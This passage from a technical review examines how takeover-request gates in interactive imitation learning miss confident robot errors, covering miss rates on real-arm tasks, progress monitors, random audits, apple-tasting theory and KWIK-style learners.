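where μᵢ and Σᵢ are the mean and covariance of those features over the demonstrations, and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the matrix invertible. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features hardly vary. Like the coverage score that Keller and colleagues use, this one leaves out the expert's actions, so it has the same blind spot for errors in familiar states.

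The combined gate fires when either signal exceeds its threshold. Judging from individual runs, Seligmann and colleagues found that plan consistency worked well when the robot made fast, jerky movements. Feature distance tended to do better when the policy retried an action endlessly or fell back on a "default" action that didn't fit the situation. They acknowledge that the combined gate can miss failures in which both features and actions are consistent, such as confidently stopping or ignoring an instruction.

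The policies' training gives another reason to expect misses when the robot stops. Seligmann and colleagues trained every policy to return to its home position after finishing a task and then remain still, so successful demonstrations end with a motionless arm at home. If the features mostly reflect the arm's position and not whether the objects are in place, an arm that goes home early will score as normal. This is an inference, and the published results don't break failures down in a way that would test it.

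### Miss rates on six real tasks

Seligmann and colleagues tested two large pretrained policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on a real arm. The tasks were stacking toy blocks (Blocks), putting cubes in a drawer (Drawer), nesting cups (Cups), moving a toy carrot into a pot (Kitchen), stacking two T-shaped objects (Stack T) and placing the cup named in an instruction in a toy mixer (Mixer). Each combination of policy and task had 62 to 235 runs, in a mix of familiar and unusual layouts.

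They publish the share of failed runs in which each signal crossed its threshold. Subtracting this from one gives the miss rate over runs:

| Task | Policy | Denoising loss | Plan consistency | Feature distance | Either of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | X-VLA | 78% | 53% | 93% | 48% |
| Blocks | π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 97% | 18% |
| Drawer | X-VLA | 23% | 60% | 4% | 4% |
| Drawer | π0.5 | 43% | 50% | 39% | 31% |
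| Cups | X-VLA | 31% | 6% | 56% | 4% |
| Kitchen | X-VLA | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kitchen | π0.5 | 86% | 11% | 99% | 11% |
| Stack T | X-VLA | 13% | 11% | 13% | 11% |
| Stack T | π0.5 | 65% | 65% | 47% | 34% |
| Mixer | X-VLA | 15% | 10% | 11% | 8% |
| Mixer | π0.5 | 70% | 83% | 76% | 67% |

The table omits π0.5 on the Cups task because its published figures are identical to X-VLA's in every entry, which is probably a copying error.

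The two signals often miss different failures. With X-VLA on the Drawer task, plan consistency missed 60% of failures and feature distance missed 4%, while with π0.5 on the Kitchen task they missed 11% and 99%. Combining them helps, but the combined miss rate still ranges from 0 to 67%, with a median of 11%. The 67% was for π0.5 on the Mixer task, the only one of the six in which the instruction changes what the robot should do. The combined signals missed only 8% of X-VLA's failures on that task, so ignored instructions may not explain the π0.5 result.

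The thresholds explain part of the variation. Seligmann and colleagues set each one from 20 successful runs, aiming to flag no more than 5% of such runs. With so few runs, the standard formula (a conformal threshold) picks the largest of the 20 scores. They warn that one odd but successful run can therefore push the threshold above most failures. Using the largest score also keeps false alarms rare. With π0.5 on the Mixer task, none of the successful test runs triggered the combined gate, so a lower threshold would probably have caught more failures without causing too many false alarms.

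The denoising-loss column is probably unfair to Diff-DAgger as Lee, Kang and Kuo designed it. Their version averages the loss over 512 noise samples. Seligmann and colleagues used 32 because 512 was too slow for these large policies, and they also adapted the loss to a related type of model.

Small calibration sets cannot explain all the missed failures. In simulation, with 100 calibration runs and more than 2,300 runs in each of four groups of tasks, feature distance missed 56% to 80% of π0.5's failures. It reportedly missed none of X-VLA's. The X-VLA figures need some caution, because the combined gate is listed as catching fewer of that policy's failures than feature distance alone, which is impossible if both use the same threshold. Still, feature distance did poorly on π0.5 in all four groups, so a signal that works for one policy may need testing again on another.

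### Judging progress from outside the policy

A monitor that doesn't use the policy's features or actions avoids some shared errors. Reward-DAgger, from Li and colleagues, uses a general-purpose model called Robometer-4B, which estimates from the camera images and the written instruction how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gate looks for a sudden loss of progress, as when an object slips from the gripper, or for a long period without any. It requests a takeover if

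(ρ_short < −0.9 and drop ≥ 0.05) or ρ_long < 0

Here ρ is the rank correlation between time and estimated progress. ρ is +1 if estimated progress always rises and −1 if it always falls. The short window covers the last 75 estimates and the long one the last 225. The drop is the highest estimate in the short window minus the current estimate. Including it prevents tiny but steady declines from triggering a request.

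Li and colleagues compared Reward-DAgger's gate with five others on four simulated household tasks, using 150 test runs for each. With the best setting for each task, its balanced accuracy was at least 0.96, higher than any other method's best. A balanced accuracy of 0.96 allows a miss rate of anywhere from 0 to 8%. More accurate settings also fired later. At a balanced accuracy of 0.80, the gate fired on average about a fifth of the way through the time allowed for a failed run, and at 0.95 it fired 30% to 45% of the way through.

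For deployment they fixed one setting, chosen jointly on four simulated tasks. On two tasks not used to choose it, its balanced accuracy came within 1.3 percentage points of that of a setting tuned on the task itself. Settings chosen on a single task transferred less well, losing an average of 1.6 to 7.7 points depending on the selection method.

The gate's main weakness is that it can react only after the failure has begun to show in the images. The long window cannot fire until it has 225 estimates. Li and colleagues say that a robot may repeat a failed grasp for several seconds before the gate fires, which limits its use where failures are dangerous or hard to undo. In driving, for example, the takeover request could come too late to prevent a collision.

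An outside model can miss failures too. If an owner wants the cup in a new place but the written instruction is still only "put the cup on the table", the model will probably rate steady movement towards the old place as progress. It can also misread an image in the same way as the policy, particularly if both learned from similar data. Li and colleagues replaced Robometer with another progress model on two simulated tasks and got similar results, but they didn't measure whether either model's errors coincide with the policy's.

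### False alarms and misses on real robots

Li and colleagues also provide evidence against the idea that gates mostly err by staying silent. On four real-robot tasks, they report, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger frequently triggered requests during successful runs, especially in the early rounds of training, while Reward-DAgger rarely did. They give no false-alarm rate, but one can work out some counts from another published score:

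return on human effort = (share of runs that succeed with the gate on) / (1 + share of runs with a request)

A run counts as successful here if the robot finishes alone or if the gate requests help while a human annotator judges that an expert could still save the task. On block stacking, before any corrections, ThriftyDAgger scored 0.606 and Diff-DAgger 0.588. With 20 runs per checkpoint, these scores are possible only if all 20 runs succeeded for both methods, with requests in 13 runs for ThriftyDAgger and 14 for Diff-DAgger. The policy succeeded without help in 65% of runs, so only about seven runs needed a request, and roughly half the requests were false alarms.

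The same arithmetic shows that Diff-DAgger also made the opposite mistake of requesting takeovers too rarely. After one round of training, it scored 0.435 on putting a marker in a cup and 0.346 on moving bread from a toaster to a bowl. On the marker task, 10 of 20 runs succeeded and the gate fired in 3. On the bread task, 9 of 20 succeeded and it fired in 6. About half the runs on each task thus failed without a request in time, and at least seven marker runs and five bread runs failed without any request. Each task had only 20 runs, and the request rate on the bread task rose steeply again one round later. Still, the counts show that a gate can switch from requesting takeovers too often to requesting them too rarely between one stage of training and the next.

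### Reading the published scores

Papers on failure detection rarely report a miss rate in the main text. Seligmann and colleagues report their main results as the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, recall is the share of failures caught, and the area summarises both over all possible thresholds. The area measures how well a signal ranks failed runs above successful ones, but a signal can rank runs well and still miss most failures at the threshold used. Feature distance has an area of 0.73 and a miss rate of 97% with π0.5 on the Blocks task, and plan consistency has an area of 0.85 and a miss rate of 83% on the Mixer task.

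The area also depends on how often the policy fails. A signal that scores runs at random has an area about equal to the share of runs that fail. On the Stack T task, X-VLA failed in 79% of runs, so STAC's area of 0.59 was worse than chance. In one group of simulated tasks, π0.5 failed in 12% of runs, so an area of 0.66 for plan consistency was more than five times the chance level.

Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether a gate's errors are missed failures or false alarms, a difference that matters to an owner worried about confident errors. With the π0.5 policy, Seligmann and colleagues' combined gate scored 0.67 on the Mixer task and 0.68 on the Drawer task. On the Mixer task, it missed 67% of the failures and raised no false alarms. On the Drawer task, it missed 31% of the failures and interrupted about a third of the successful runs.

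The number of runs behind each half of the score also matters. Seligmann and colleagues set aside 20 successful runs for calibration, which left only about two for X-VLA on the Stack T task. The combined gate raised no false alarms there, but with so few runs, that is almost no evidence of a low false-alarm rate.

Because late alarms still count as detections, Seligmann et al. and Li et al. also measure detection time. Both assign a missed failure the full length of the run, so an average of 0.5 could mean that every failure was flagged halfway through, or that half were flagged immediately and the rest were missed. Neither measure gives the delay between the mistake and the alarm, because neither group labelled when each run went wrong.

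### What the usual tests reward

Even a true miss rate depends on which failures the test contains. Most failures in Seligmann and colleagues' real-robot runs occurred with unusual layouts, so a signal that detected only unusual layouts would have caught many of them. That signal might be useless for mistakes in ordinary surroundings.

The standard test on LIBERO-10, which mainly rewards telling well-demonstrated tasks from poorly demonstrated ones, has a similar weakness. In October 2026, Keller and colleagues showed this with a comparison score that knows only how many demonstrations each task has:

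u = 1/(1 + n)

where n is the number of demonstrations. This score ignores the camera, the robot and the policy, and it gives every situation within a task the same value. Yet its rank correlation with success across tasks was 0.82, compared with 0.75 for disagreement between two policies and 0.77 for their best coverage score. At the start of the test, when seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations at all and the policy almost always failed them, the count alone reached 0.94.

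The count also did as well as the best signals at choosing which situations to hand to a stronger policy. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is choice with perfect hindsight, it scored 0.52, against 0.50 and 0.51 for the two coverage scores and 0.48 for policy disagreement. Recognising poorly covered tasks is still useful when a robot meets new tasks and has no count for them.

The signals did much worse at predicting failure within a task. After ten rounds of added demonstrations, the area under the ROC curve was 0.61 for the better coverage score and 0.55 for policy disagreement, where 0.5 is chance. The test is part of the problem, because about 44% of the variation in outcomes was between repeated runs from the same starting situation, which no signal computed before the run could predict. The standard test therefore cannot show whether the signals are useful within a task.

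Keller and colleagues also explain how a signal can do well by accident. The spread of actions sampled from a single policy reflects randomness in the policy's output and is not designed to measure missing knowledge. But at the start of the test, its rank correlation with how few demonstrations a task had was 0.64, because the policy's actions happened to vary more on tasks it had never seen. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation was 0.21.

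To test the signals within tasks, Keller and colleagues altered the camera images, the instructions or the scene. Prediction of failure improved to between 0.75 and 0.79. But the stronger policy had trained on the same kinds of alteration, and the alterations were visible in the inputs, so this is evidence about unfamiliar situations, not about confident errors in familiar ones. The better coverage score almost perfectly detected some alterations that lowered the policy's success rate by less than 20 percentage points, but only moderately detected changes to the scene that lowered it by about 40.

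One alteration shifted only the robot's reading of its own hand position, by 3 cm. Scores for the policy as a whole barely changed, with areas under the curve between 0.50 and 0.62 for telling altered readings from normal ones. A separate score for the position reading detected every case, but a designer has to think to monitor that input before it goes wrong.

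## Why retraining can leave the error in place, and how to find it

Retraining can leave a missed error in place because, in gated imitation learning, the gate also determines which states the expert labels. Where the gate's signal stays low, the expert supplies no actions, so the retrained policy gets no new labels for the states where it is confidently wrong.

### A region that never gets a label

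Suppose a learner makes 1,000 decisions in each round of training. Fifty of them (5%) fall in a region where the learner is always wrong and the signal is always low. Everywhere else, the gate catches every error and raises one false alarm for each error it catches. Retraining on the expert's answers removes most of those errors before the next round.

| Round | Requests | Labels from the region | Errors elsewhere | Errors in the region | Miss rate |
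|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| 2 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 56% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 50 | 83% |

Requests fall by 90% and total errors fall from 150 to 60, so the learner is improving. But the 50 errors in the region remain, and they make up a growing share of the total. DAgger, whose expert labels every visited state, would have collected 150 labels from the region in three rounds, but it would have needed 3,000 labels in all, compared with 300 for the gate.

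The example assumes that labels from other states don't change what the learner does in the region. In practice they might, because neural networks generalise. Retraining could correct the error there by accident or spread it, and the members of a newly trained ensemble might disagree in the region for the first time. But the training data give no particular reason to expect any of these outcomes.

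Some systems do use the steps that nobody labelled. In AIM, Cai and colleagues store the learner's own steps separately and use them to train the gate, but they train the policy only on the human's actions. In FIRE, Ablett and colleagues train the failure predictor to distinguish the expert's state–action pairs from the learner's, and they treat uncorrected steps as non-expert behaviour. The predictor could then raise an alarm in a region the expert has never labelled, but it could do so even if the learner's actions there were right.

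In an early driving experiment, a simulated car stopped requesting help while it was still making errors. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, taught the car to weave through slower highway traffic by choosing whether to stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. The car asked the teacher for a demonstration if its classifier had low confidence in the chosen action, or if its current state was too far from the nearest recorded one. With a single hand-picked confidence threshold, the requests stopped after 1,008 demonstrations. In a 1,000-step test drive, the car still spent 3.8% of the time in contact with another vehicle, typically because it had merged too closely. The teacher had no collisions on the same road.

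Chernova and Veloso got better results when they calculated a separate threshold for each part of the classifier. The requests stopped after only 504 demonstrations, and the collision rate was 1.9%. They set each threshold at the average confidence of the held-out demonstrations that the classifier got wrong. Some errors will usually have above-average confidence and so trigger no request. The mean doubt that Kelly and colleagues used as a threshold in HG-DAgger has the same problem. Because the held-out states all come from demonstrations, regions without demonstrations don't affect the thresholds.

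### How a learner can overlook a whole group

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled. A common method, uncertainty sampling, requests a label for the example on which the current model is least certain. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, use a small example to show that the method can produce a worse classifier than the best one available, however many labels the learner requests.

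The examples lie on a line in four groups. The learner has to pick a threshold and label everything to its left negative and everything to its right positive. Dasgupta and Hsu's error figures imply that the left half of the third group is negative and the right half positive:

| Group, from left to right | Share of examples | True label | Wrong under the learner's threshold | Wrong under the best threshold |
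|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | negative | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | positive | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 5% | half negative, half positive | 0 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 45% | positive | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

A small initial random sample will probably come from the two outer groups. The learner puts its threshold between them, inside the third group, and queries the label of the point nearest the threshold. That label moves the threshold slightly within the group, so every later query falls there too. The learner never queries the second group because it classifies every point there as negative with high confidence.

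Labeling randomly chosen examples would have prevented this with little effort. A random sample of 10 examples misses the second group about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), but a sample of 59 misses it only about 5% of the time.

*Uncertainty Sampling is Preconditioned Stochastic Gradient Descent on Zero-One Loss* (2018) helps to explain why the learner gets stuck, by showing that a version of uncertainty sampling settles where small changes to the model no longer reduce a smoothed measure of the error rate. In the example, moving the threshold left first raises the error from 5% to 7.5%, at the edge of the third group, and then lowers it to 2.5% on the far side of the second group. The paper also notes that the bias in uncertainty sampling can be useful, since training on a well-chosen subset of labels sometimes gives a lower error than training on labels for all the data.

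Other results also suggest that the example is not typical. *Convergence of Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2021) proves that one sampling scheme reaches the best predictor for linear models. In experiments on text, *Sampling Bias in Deep Active Classification* (2019) found no evidence that choosing uncertain examples left the final training sample unbalanced between classes. But a balanced sample could still omit a group within a class. For example, the driving data might include plenty of braking but none where the learner fails. *D-CALM* (2023), which also concerns text classification, warns that a model may never select the examples on which it is "confidently wrong".

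Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes algorithms that avoid this problem. They track every threshold that the labels so far leave plausible, and request a label for any example those thresholds would classify differently. Labels from the outer groups leave every threshold between them plausible, so the learner will request labels from the second group. A policy ensemble approximates this with only a few candidates. If training puts all five members' thresholds in the third group, they all classify the second group the same way, even though the labels so far don't determine how it should be classified.

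### Apple tasting

In active learning, a stored example can usually be labeled later, but a robot moves on from each state, so it can get feedback on whether its action was right only if the gate requests it at the time.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) named this kind of problem in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. A learner inspects each apple and either tastes or discards it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner only finds out whether an apple was good by tasting it. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, give the example of a prisoner who is kept in custody because he is predicted to reoffend, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. For a gate, requesting a takeover corresponds to tasting. The expert's answer reveals a false alarm, but the expert gives no answer when the gate misses an error.

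Take a learner that would make at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses if it received feedback after every decision. Helmbold and colleagues show how to convert it into one that receives feedback only after tasting. Over T decisions, the converted learner makes on average at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋)

mistakes. With M₊ = M₋ = 10 and T = 10,000, this is about 642 mistakes instead of 20.

A rough calculation explains the square root. Suppose that, with probability q, the learner tastes an apple it would otherwise discard. Over T decisions, this leads to up to qT needless tastings. A hidden error recurs about 1/q times before a random tasting exposes it, so M₋ such errors cause about M₋/q misses. The sum qT + M₋/q is smallest at q = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T·M₋). For one hidden error in 10,000 decisions, the best q is 1%, giving about 100 needless takeover requests and about 100 misses.

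This treats a miss as no worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best q in the same example rises to 10%, which gives about 1,000 false alarms and 10 misses.

Raman and colleagues show that the extra mistakes are sometimes unavoidable when the learner gets feedback only on request. In their example, there is an unlimited number of possible states, and exactly one requires help. With full feedback, the learner makes only one mistake in that state. With feedback only on request, the expected number of mistakes grows with √T. If instead every state but one requires help, the learner can ask every time until it finds the exception, so it makes only one mistake.

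Nearly all earlier algorithms for apple tasting choose some tastings at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) gives the first widely applicable method without random choices, and shows that it can succeed wherever a randomised learner can, provided one of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Such a method still has to taste to get feedback.

Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, tested whether random checks with the expert help in imitation learning. Their learner labels the words of a sentence from left to right. When it is uncertain, it can take a suggestion from a crude source, such as a small dictionary, or ask the expert for the label. A second classifier predicts whether the expert would disagree with the suggestion. If it predicts agreement, the learner uses the suggestion and doesn't ask the expert. Without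 random checks, the classifier would therefore get no feedback on suggestions it wrongly accepted.

To expose those mistakes, the system sometimes asks the expert anyway, with a basic probability of

√((m + 1)/t)

where m is the number of the classifier's mistakes so far and t the number of tastings. With no mistakes, the probability is 10% after 100 tastings and 1% after 10,000. Brantley and colleagues adjust it to ask more often about very common suggestions.

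An experiment compared the same system with and without these random checks on three tasks. Without them, the system learned faster but ended up substantially worse at finding names in English text and key phrases in scientific papers. The checks made little difference to tagging parts of speech in Greek. These results are averages over three runs with a simulated expert, but they are useful to gate designers because only the random checks differed.

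The same experiments also support asking when uncertain, because learners that did so needed fewer labels than DAgger to reach a given performance on all three tasks. A gate and random checks can therefore work together. The gate finds most of the errors with few labels, and the checks find some of those it misses.

### What random audits can find

In a robot-gated system, an audit query does the job of the random tasting. If each unflagged visit to a region has a probability q of an audit, the probability that n visits produce at least one label is

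1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With an audit rate of q = 1% and n = 300 visits to the region, the chance of getting at least one label from it is about 95%. If the region accounts for 5% of all decisions, 300 visits take about 6,000 decisions. In the three-round example, a 1% audit rate would add about 27 requests to the gate's 300 and have a 78% chance of producing at least one label from the region.

Audits can also be used to estimate how many errors the gate misses, which the log of requests cannot. If the system audits 10% of unflagged states and the expert finds five errors, there were probably about 50 errors among all the unflagged states. The gate caught 100 errors in round 1, so the estimated miss rate is 50/150, or 33%. A single round at q = 1% audits too few states for a reliable estimate. It would find no errors in the region about 60% of the time, and a single error found would count as 100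 errors in the estimate.

If the true error rate among unflagged states is p, the probability that n audits find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n clean audits put an upper limit of about 3/n on the error rate with 95% confidence. After 300 clean audits, the limit is 1%. Lowering it to one error in 10,000 unflagged states takes 30,000 clean audits. At five decisions a second and an audit rate of 1%, those audits take about 167 hours of driving.

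The calculation assumes that the audits are independent, that the expert's answers are right and that neither the policy nor the surroundings change. Retraining changes the policy, so audits of the old policy don't strictly bound the error rate of the new one. The calculation also doesn't measure severity, so an error rate of one in 10,000 could come entirely from hesitations or entirely from collisions.

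Rare and severe errors are therefore the hardest for audits to catch. If a dangerous situation comes up once in 100,000 decisions, or about every five and a half hours, 300 visits take nearly 1,700 hours. The learner makes the mistake 99 times on average before an audit first catches it. Raising q to 10% in dangerous places, such as junctions, cuts the visits needed for a 95% chance of a label from 300 to 29, but the designer has to know which places are dangerous.

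One label may also be too little to change what the policy does. In the stopped-car example, the policy relies on the car's speed and gives little weight to the colour of the light. If an audit adds one frame of the expert setting off at green to 300 frames of standing at red, training to minimise squared error gives an output of about 1/301 on a scale from 0 ("stay") to 1 ("drive"), so the car still doesn't move.

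One response is to give the audited example more weight. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford) corrects the bias of selective labelling by weighting each label, typically by one over the probability of asking for it. An audit at q = 1% then counts as 100 examples. In the traffic-light case, the output rises only to 100/400, or 0.25. Even the right weight cannot make up for features that fail to separate the two situations, and large weights let a few chance audits dominate training. The paper controls that variation to prove bounds on how many labels the learner needs.

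A lone label might also help by making the ensemble members disagree. If each member trains on its own random resample, the probability that some but not all of five members receive the label is about 89%. If a single example is enough to noticeably change the members that receive it, they will start to disagree with the others, and the gate may request takeovers in a region where it had requested none. This possibility follows from the arithmetic of bootstrapping.

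For some errors, no number of audits will improve the policy. If the expert brakes because of a horn that the learner cannot hear, we can learn from the expert's answers that the learner is often wrong, but not how to tell when it is wrong. Fixing this error requires adding a microphone so that the learner can detect the horn.

### Corrections that the expert starts

An expert who is watching can step in without waiting for a request or an audit. Chernova and Veloso added this option to their highway-driving system because they observed that the car still chose wrong actions with high confidence, usually after generalising too far from its examples.

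The Corrective Demonstration method stores the state in which the car chose each action. If the teacher enters a different action while the car is carrying out its choice, the system adds the stored state and the teacher's action to the training data, so the correction applies to the moment of the mistake. For example, when the car has come too close to the one ahead, the teacher can indicate that it should have changed lanes earlier. An expert who takes the wheel at that point demonstrates how to get out of the situation but doesn't correct the decision that led to it.

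| How the system chose demonstrations | Demonstrations | Collisions (share of test time) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher chose, without making corrections | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| The gate chose, with one threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| The gate chose, with several thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| The teacher corrected mistakes, without a gate | 547 | 0% |
| Several thresholds plus corrections | 703 | 0% |

Each count includes the same 300 initial demonstrations. The teacher did badly when she had to guess in advance which examples would help, but well when she could respond to mistakes she had seen. Chernova and Veloso conclude that the gate is better than a person at detecting where the learner lacks examples, but worse at spotting mistakes.

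The zero collision rates should be read with some caution. With corrections available, training continued until the teacher saw nothing left to correct, while training for the gate-only versions stopped when the takeover requests stopped. The test lasted 1,000 steps, or 200 seconds of driving. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 steps without a collision would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.3% per step, and the real upper limit is higher because successive steps aren't independent.

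Adding the gate to the corrections raised the number of demonstrations from 547 to 703. The gate's benefit comes during training, because a takeover request can prevent a mistake, while a correction comes only after the car has made one.

The main drawback is that the expert has to pay attention the whole time. Chernova and Veloso slowed their simulator from five frames a second to two so that the teacher could make accurate corrections, but nobody can slow down traffic on a real road. Their teacher also had only three actions to choose from, and it would be much harder to say afterward exactly how a robot arm should have moved. Ablett and colleagues add that the expert can't know beforehand how many corrections the learner will need. If a learner makes one confident error an hour at five decisions a second, the expert watches 18,000 decisions to correct one.

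An attentive expert's silence is some evidence that the learner's actions looked acceptable, but silence after the expert leaves is not. Even an attentive expert can overlook things, and an audit has the advantage of making the expert consider one particular state.

### Searching where labels are missing

Audits become more efficient if the system directs them towards groups of states that have few labels. Dasgupta and Hsu's own remedy for the overlooked group works on this principle. It sorts the unlabelled examples into clusters of similar ones, draws random examples from each cluster, and splits a cluster when its labels turn out to be mixed. One of their rules samples each cluster in proportion to

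(share of examples in the cluster) × (highest plausible error rate in the cluster)

The learner could be wrong on every example in a cluster without labels, so the cluster's highest plausible error rate is 100%. Suppose such a cluster has 5% of the examples, and the other 95% are in a well-labelled cluster whose error rate is at most 2%. Multiplying each cluster's share of the examples by its highest plausible error rate gives 0.05 and 0.019, so about 72% of the questions go to the cluster without labels. An uncertainty gate, by contrast, can skip a region where the learner is confident, even if nobody has ever checked it.

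The clusters have to separate errors from correct actions. If the sorting uses image features in which red and green lights look alike, it will put stops at red and stops at green in one cluster, and the many correct stops at red will make the cluster seem safe. The method can also direct too many questions to a cluster where they don't help. In Dasgupta and Hsu's example, two clusters each hold half of the data. In one, 5% of the points have the minority label and the cluster could be split into pure parts, while in the other, the labels stay evenly mixed however finely the cluster is split. The rule assigns ten times as many questions to the second cluster, and random sampling would do better.

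When an error is too rare to wait for, testers have to create the situation in which they expect it. A tester who suspects that a car relies on its own speed can stop it at a simulated red light, turn the light green and see whether it sets off. Twenty such tests take minutes, while a rare combination might take months to come up 20 times on the road. If the car sets off in all 20, the failure rate in that situation is below about 14% with 95% confidence. Getting that limit under 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but tiring on a real robot. The result applies only to the staged situation, and to the road only as far as the simulator resembles it.

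*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) is a theoretical study of a learner that picks which item from a known collection to classify next, but gets feedback only when it predicts the positive label. A tester with a list of recorded or simulated scenes is in a similar position, and cannot test situations that aren't on the list.

| Method | Confident errors it can find | Confident errors it tends to miss | Main cost |
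|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | recurring errors, including ones nobody suspects | rare errors | labels for actions that are mostly correct |
| Corrections by the expert | errors that a person notices in time | fast or subtle errors, and any that occur when nobody is watching | constant attention |
| Staged tests | rare errors that a tester can think of | errors nobody has imagined | designing scenes and a safe place to fail |

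An outside progress monitor can help identify runs for the expert to review. Good candidates are runs where the monitor detects a problem but the gate doesn't request a takeover.

Recent robotics experiments combine some of these methods with a gate, but they reveal little about what each method contributes. In 2025, Cai and colleagues reported a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency for AIM, whose gate learns from human-supervised runs. They compared complete systems, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from the supervised runs. The main ConformalDAgger experiments don't isolate the effect of random prompts either, because the competing gates received them too. To measure the effect of audits on robots, an experiment would have to train the same gated learner with and without audits, then have an expert label every state in a final set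 of runs to count the remaining confident errors.

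## Guarantees for learners that ask when unsure

Random audits usually reveal an error only after the learner has been making it for some time. Learning theorists have tried to rule out such errors in advance by proving that certain kinds of learners are seldom wrong without asking. Most of these proofs assume realizability, which means that the true expert policy is among the hypotheses the learner considers. If it isn't, the learner can stop asking while it is still wrong.

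### Learners that may answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that may decline to predict. For each input, it either predicts the output or answers "I don't know" and then observes the correct output. A run fails if any prediction is more than ε from the truth, and the probability of a failed run must not exceed δ. The number of "I don't know" answers is also limited, since otherwise the learner could decline every time. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the guarantee still holds for a robot whose own actions determine what it sees next. In gated imitation, "I don't know" corresponds to a takeover request, and one confident error would fail the run.

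In their first example, an agent chooses a route. Each stretch of road has three known features, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one trip, the agent knows that a stretch with features (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and one with (1, 0, 0) costs 1. It can deduce that (0, 1, 1) costs 3 − 1 = 2, whatever the weights are. Its observations don't determine the cost of (0, 0, 1), so it outputs "I don't know" for that stretch and next tries the route containing it. An agent that only fitted weights to the data might estimate that this route costs 14 when it costs 12, and so stay forever on one that costs 13.

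The deduction relies on the assumption that costs are weighted sums. Suppose that stretches with both the first and second features cost an extra 1. Then (0, 1, 1) actually costs 1, but the learner still answers 2 without asking.

Li, Littman and Walsh say that predictions need not be accurate if the truth is outside the hypothesis class, but they still require the limit on "I don't know" answers to hold. For example, their simplest algorithm keeps every hypothesis that fits the answers so far, predicts when all of them agree, and asks when they disagree. Each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis, so the algorithm asks at most N − 1 questions for a class of N hypotheses.

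They apply it to a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With ten patrons there are 90 hypotheses about who is who, so 89 questions are enough, even though the patrons can form 1,024 groups. The assumption that only one patron starts fights would be wrong in a bar with three patrons, Ann, Bob and Cy, if Ann and Bob both started fights and Cy prevented them.

| In the bar | Hypotheses left | What they predict | Learner | Truth |
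|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | they disagree | asks | fight |
| Ann and Bob | 2 | they disagree | asks | fight |
| Bob | 1 (Ann starts fights, Cy prevents them) | no fight | predicts no fight | fight |

After two questions, the learner has one hypothesis left and never asks again. It is wrong every time Bob comes alone.

The algorithm can discover that its hypothesis class is wrong by running out of hypotheses. But when there are only two possible outputs, its own questions can never eliminate every hypothesis. It asks only when the remaining hypotheses disagree, so at least one of them predicts each output, and at least one survives whatever the answer is. An audit query on an evening when Bob is alone would eliminate the last hypothesis and expose the problem.

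A learner that must be certain before it predicts can need a very large number of examples, even when its hypothesis class contains the correct hypothesis. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of finding the single positive item among all strings of n bits. A learner that guesses "negative" until it sees the positive item makes one mistake, but one that must be sure may need 2ⁿ − 1 examples, which is over a million for n = 20. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, relax the requirement that the learner can represent its environment without error and find that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems.

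### Acting with the lowest probability

A human expert doesn't always do the same thing in the same situation, so a single surprising action can't eliminate a hypothesis. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, handle this with a learner that keeps a weight for every model of the expert it considers. A model gives the probability of each action, given everything that has happened so far. At each step, the learner does the following:

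1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities the model gave to the expert's past actions, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The learner's own past actions don't count as evidence about the expert, so it avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.
2. It ranks the models by weight. A model belongs to the leading set if its weight is at least α times the total weight of all models ranked at or above it, itself included.
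3. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives that action.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability that remains, the expert chooses the action.

As a formula,

query probability = 1 − Σₐ min π(a | history)

where the minimum runs over the models π in the leading set.

Suppose there are two actions, a and b. Model A gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, model B gives 0.97 and 0.03, and model C gives 0.02 and 0.98.

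| Leading set | Lowest probability of a | Lowest probability of b | Query probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| A, B and C | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 |

A single model that disagrees raises the query probability from 2% to 95%, and adding more models that agree with A and B wouldn't lower it. But a single disagreeing model has less effect on ensemble variance as the ensemble grows.

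Suppose C is the true model, so the expert nearly always takes action b. The learner hands over on 95% of steps if C is in the leading set, but otherwise it takes action a on 95% of steps and asks on only 2%. How long it keeps making this error depends on why C is missing from the set.

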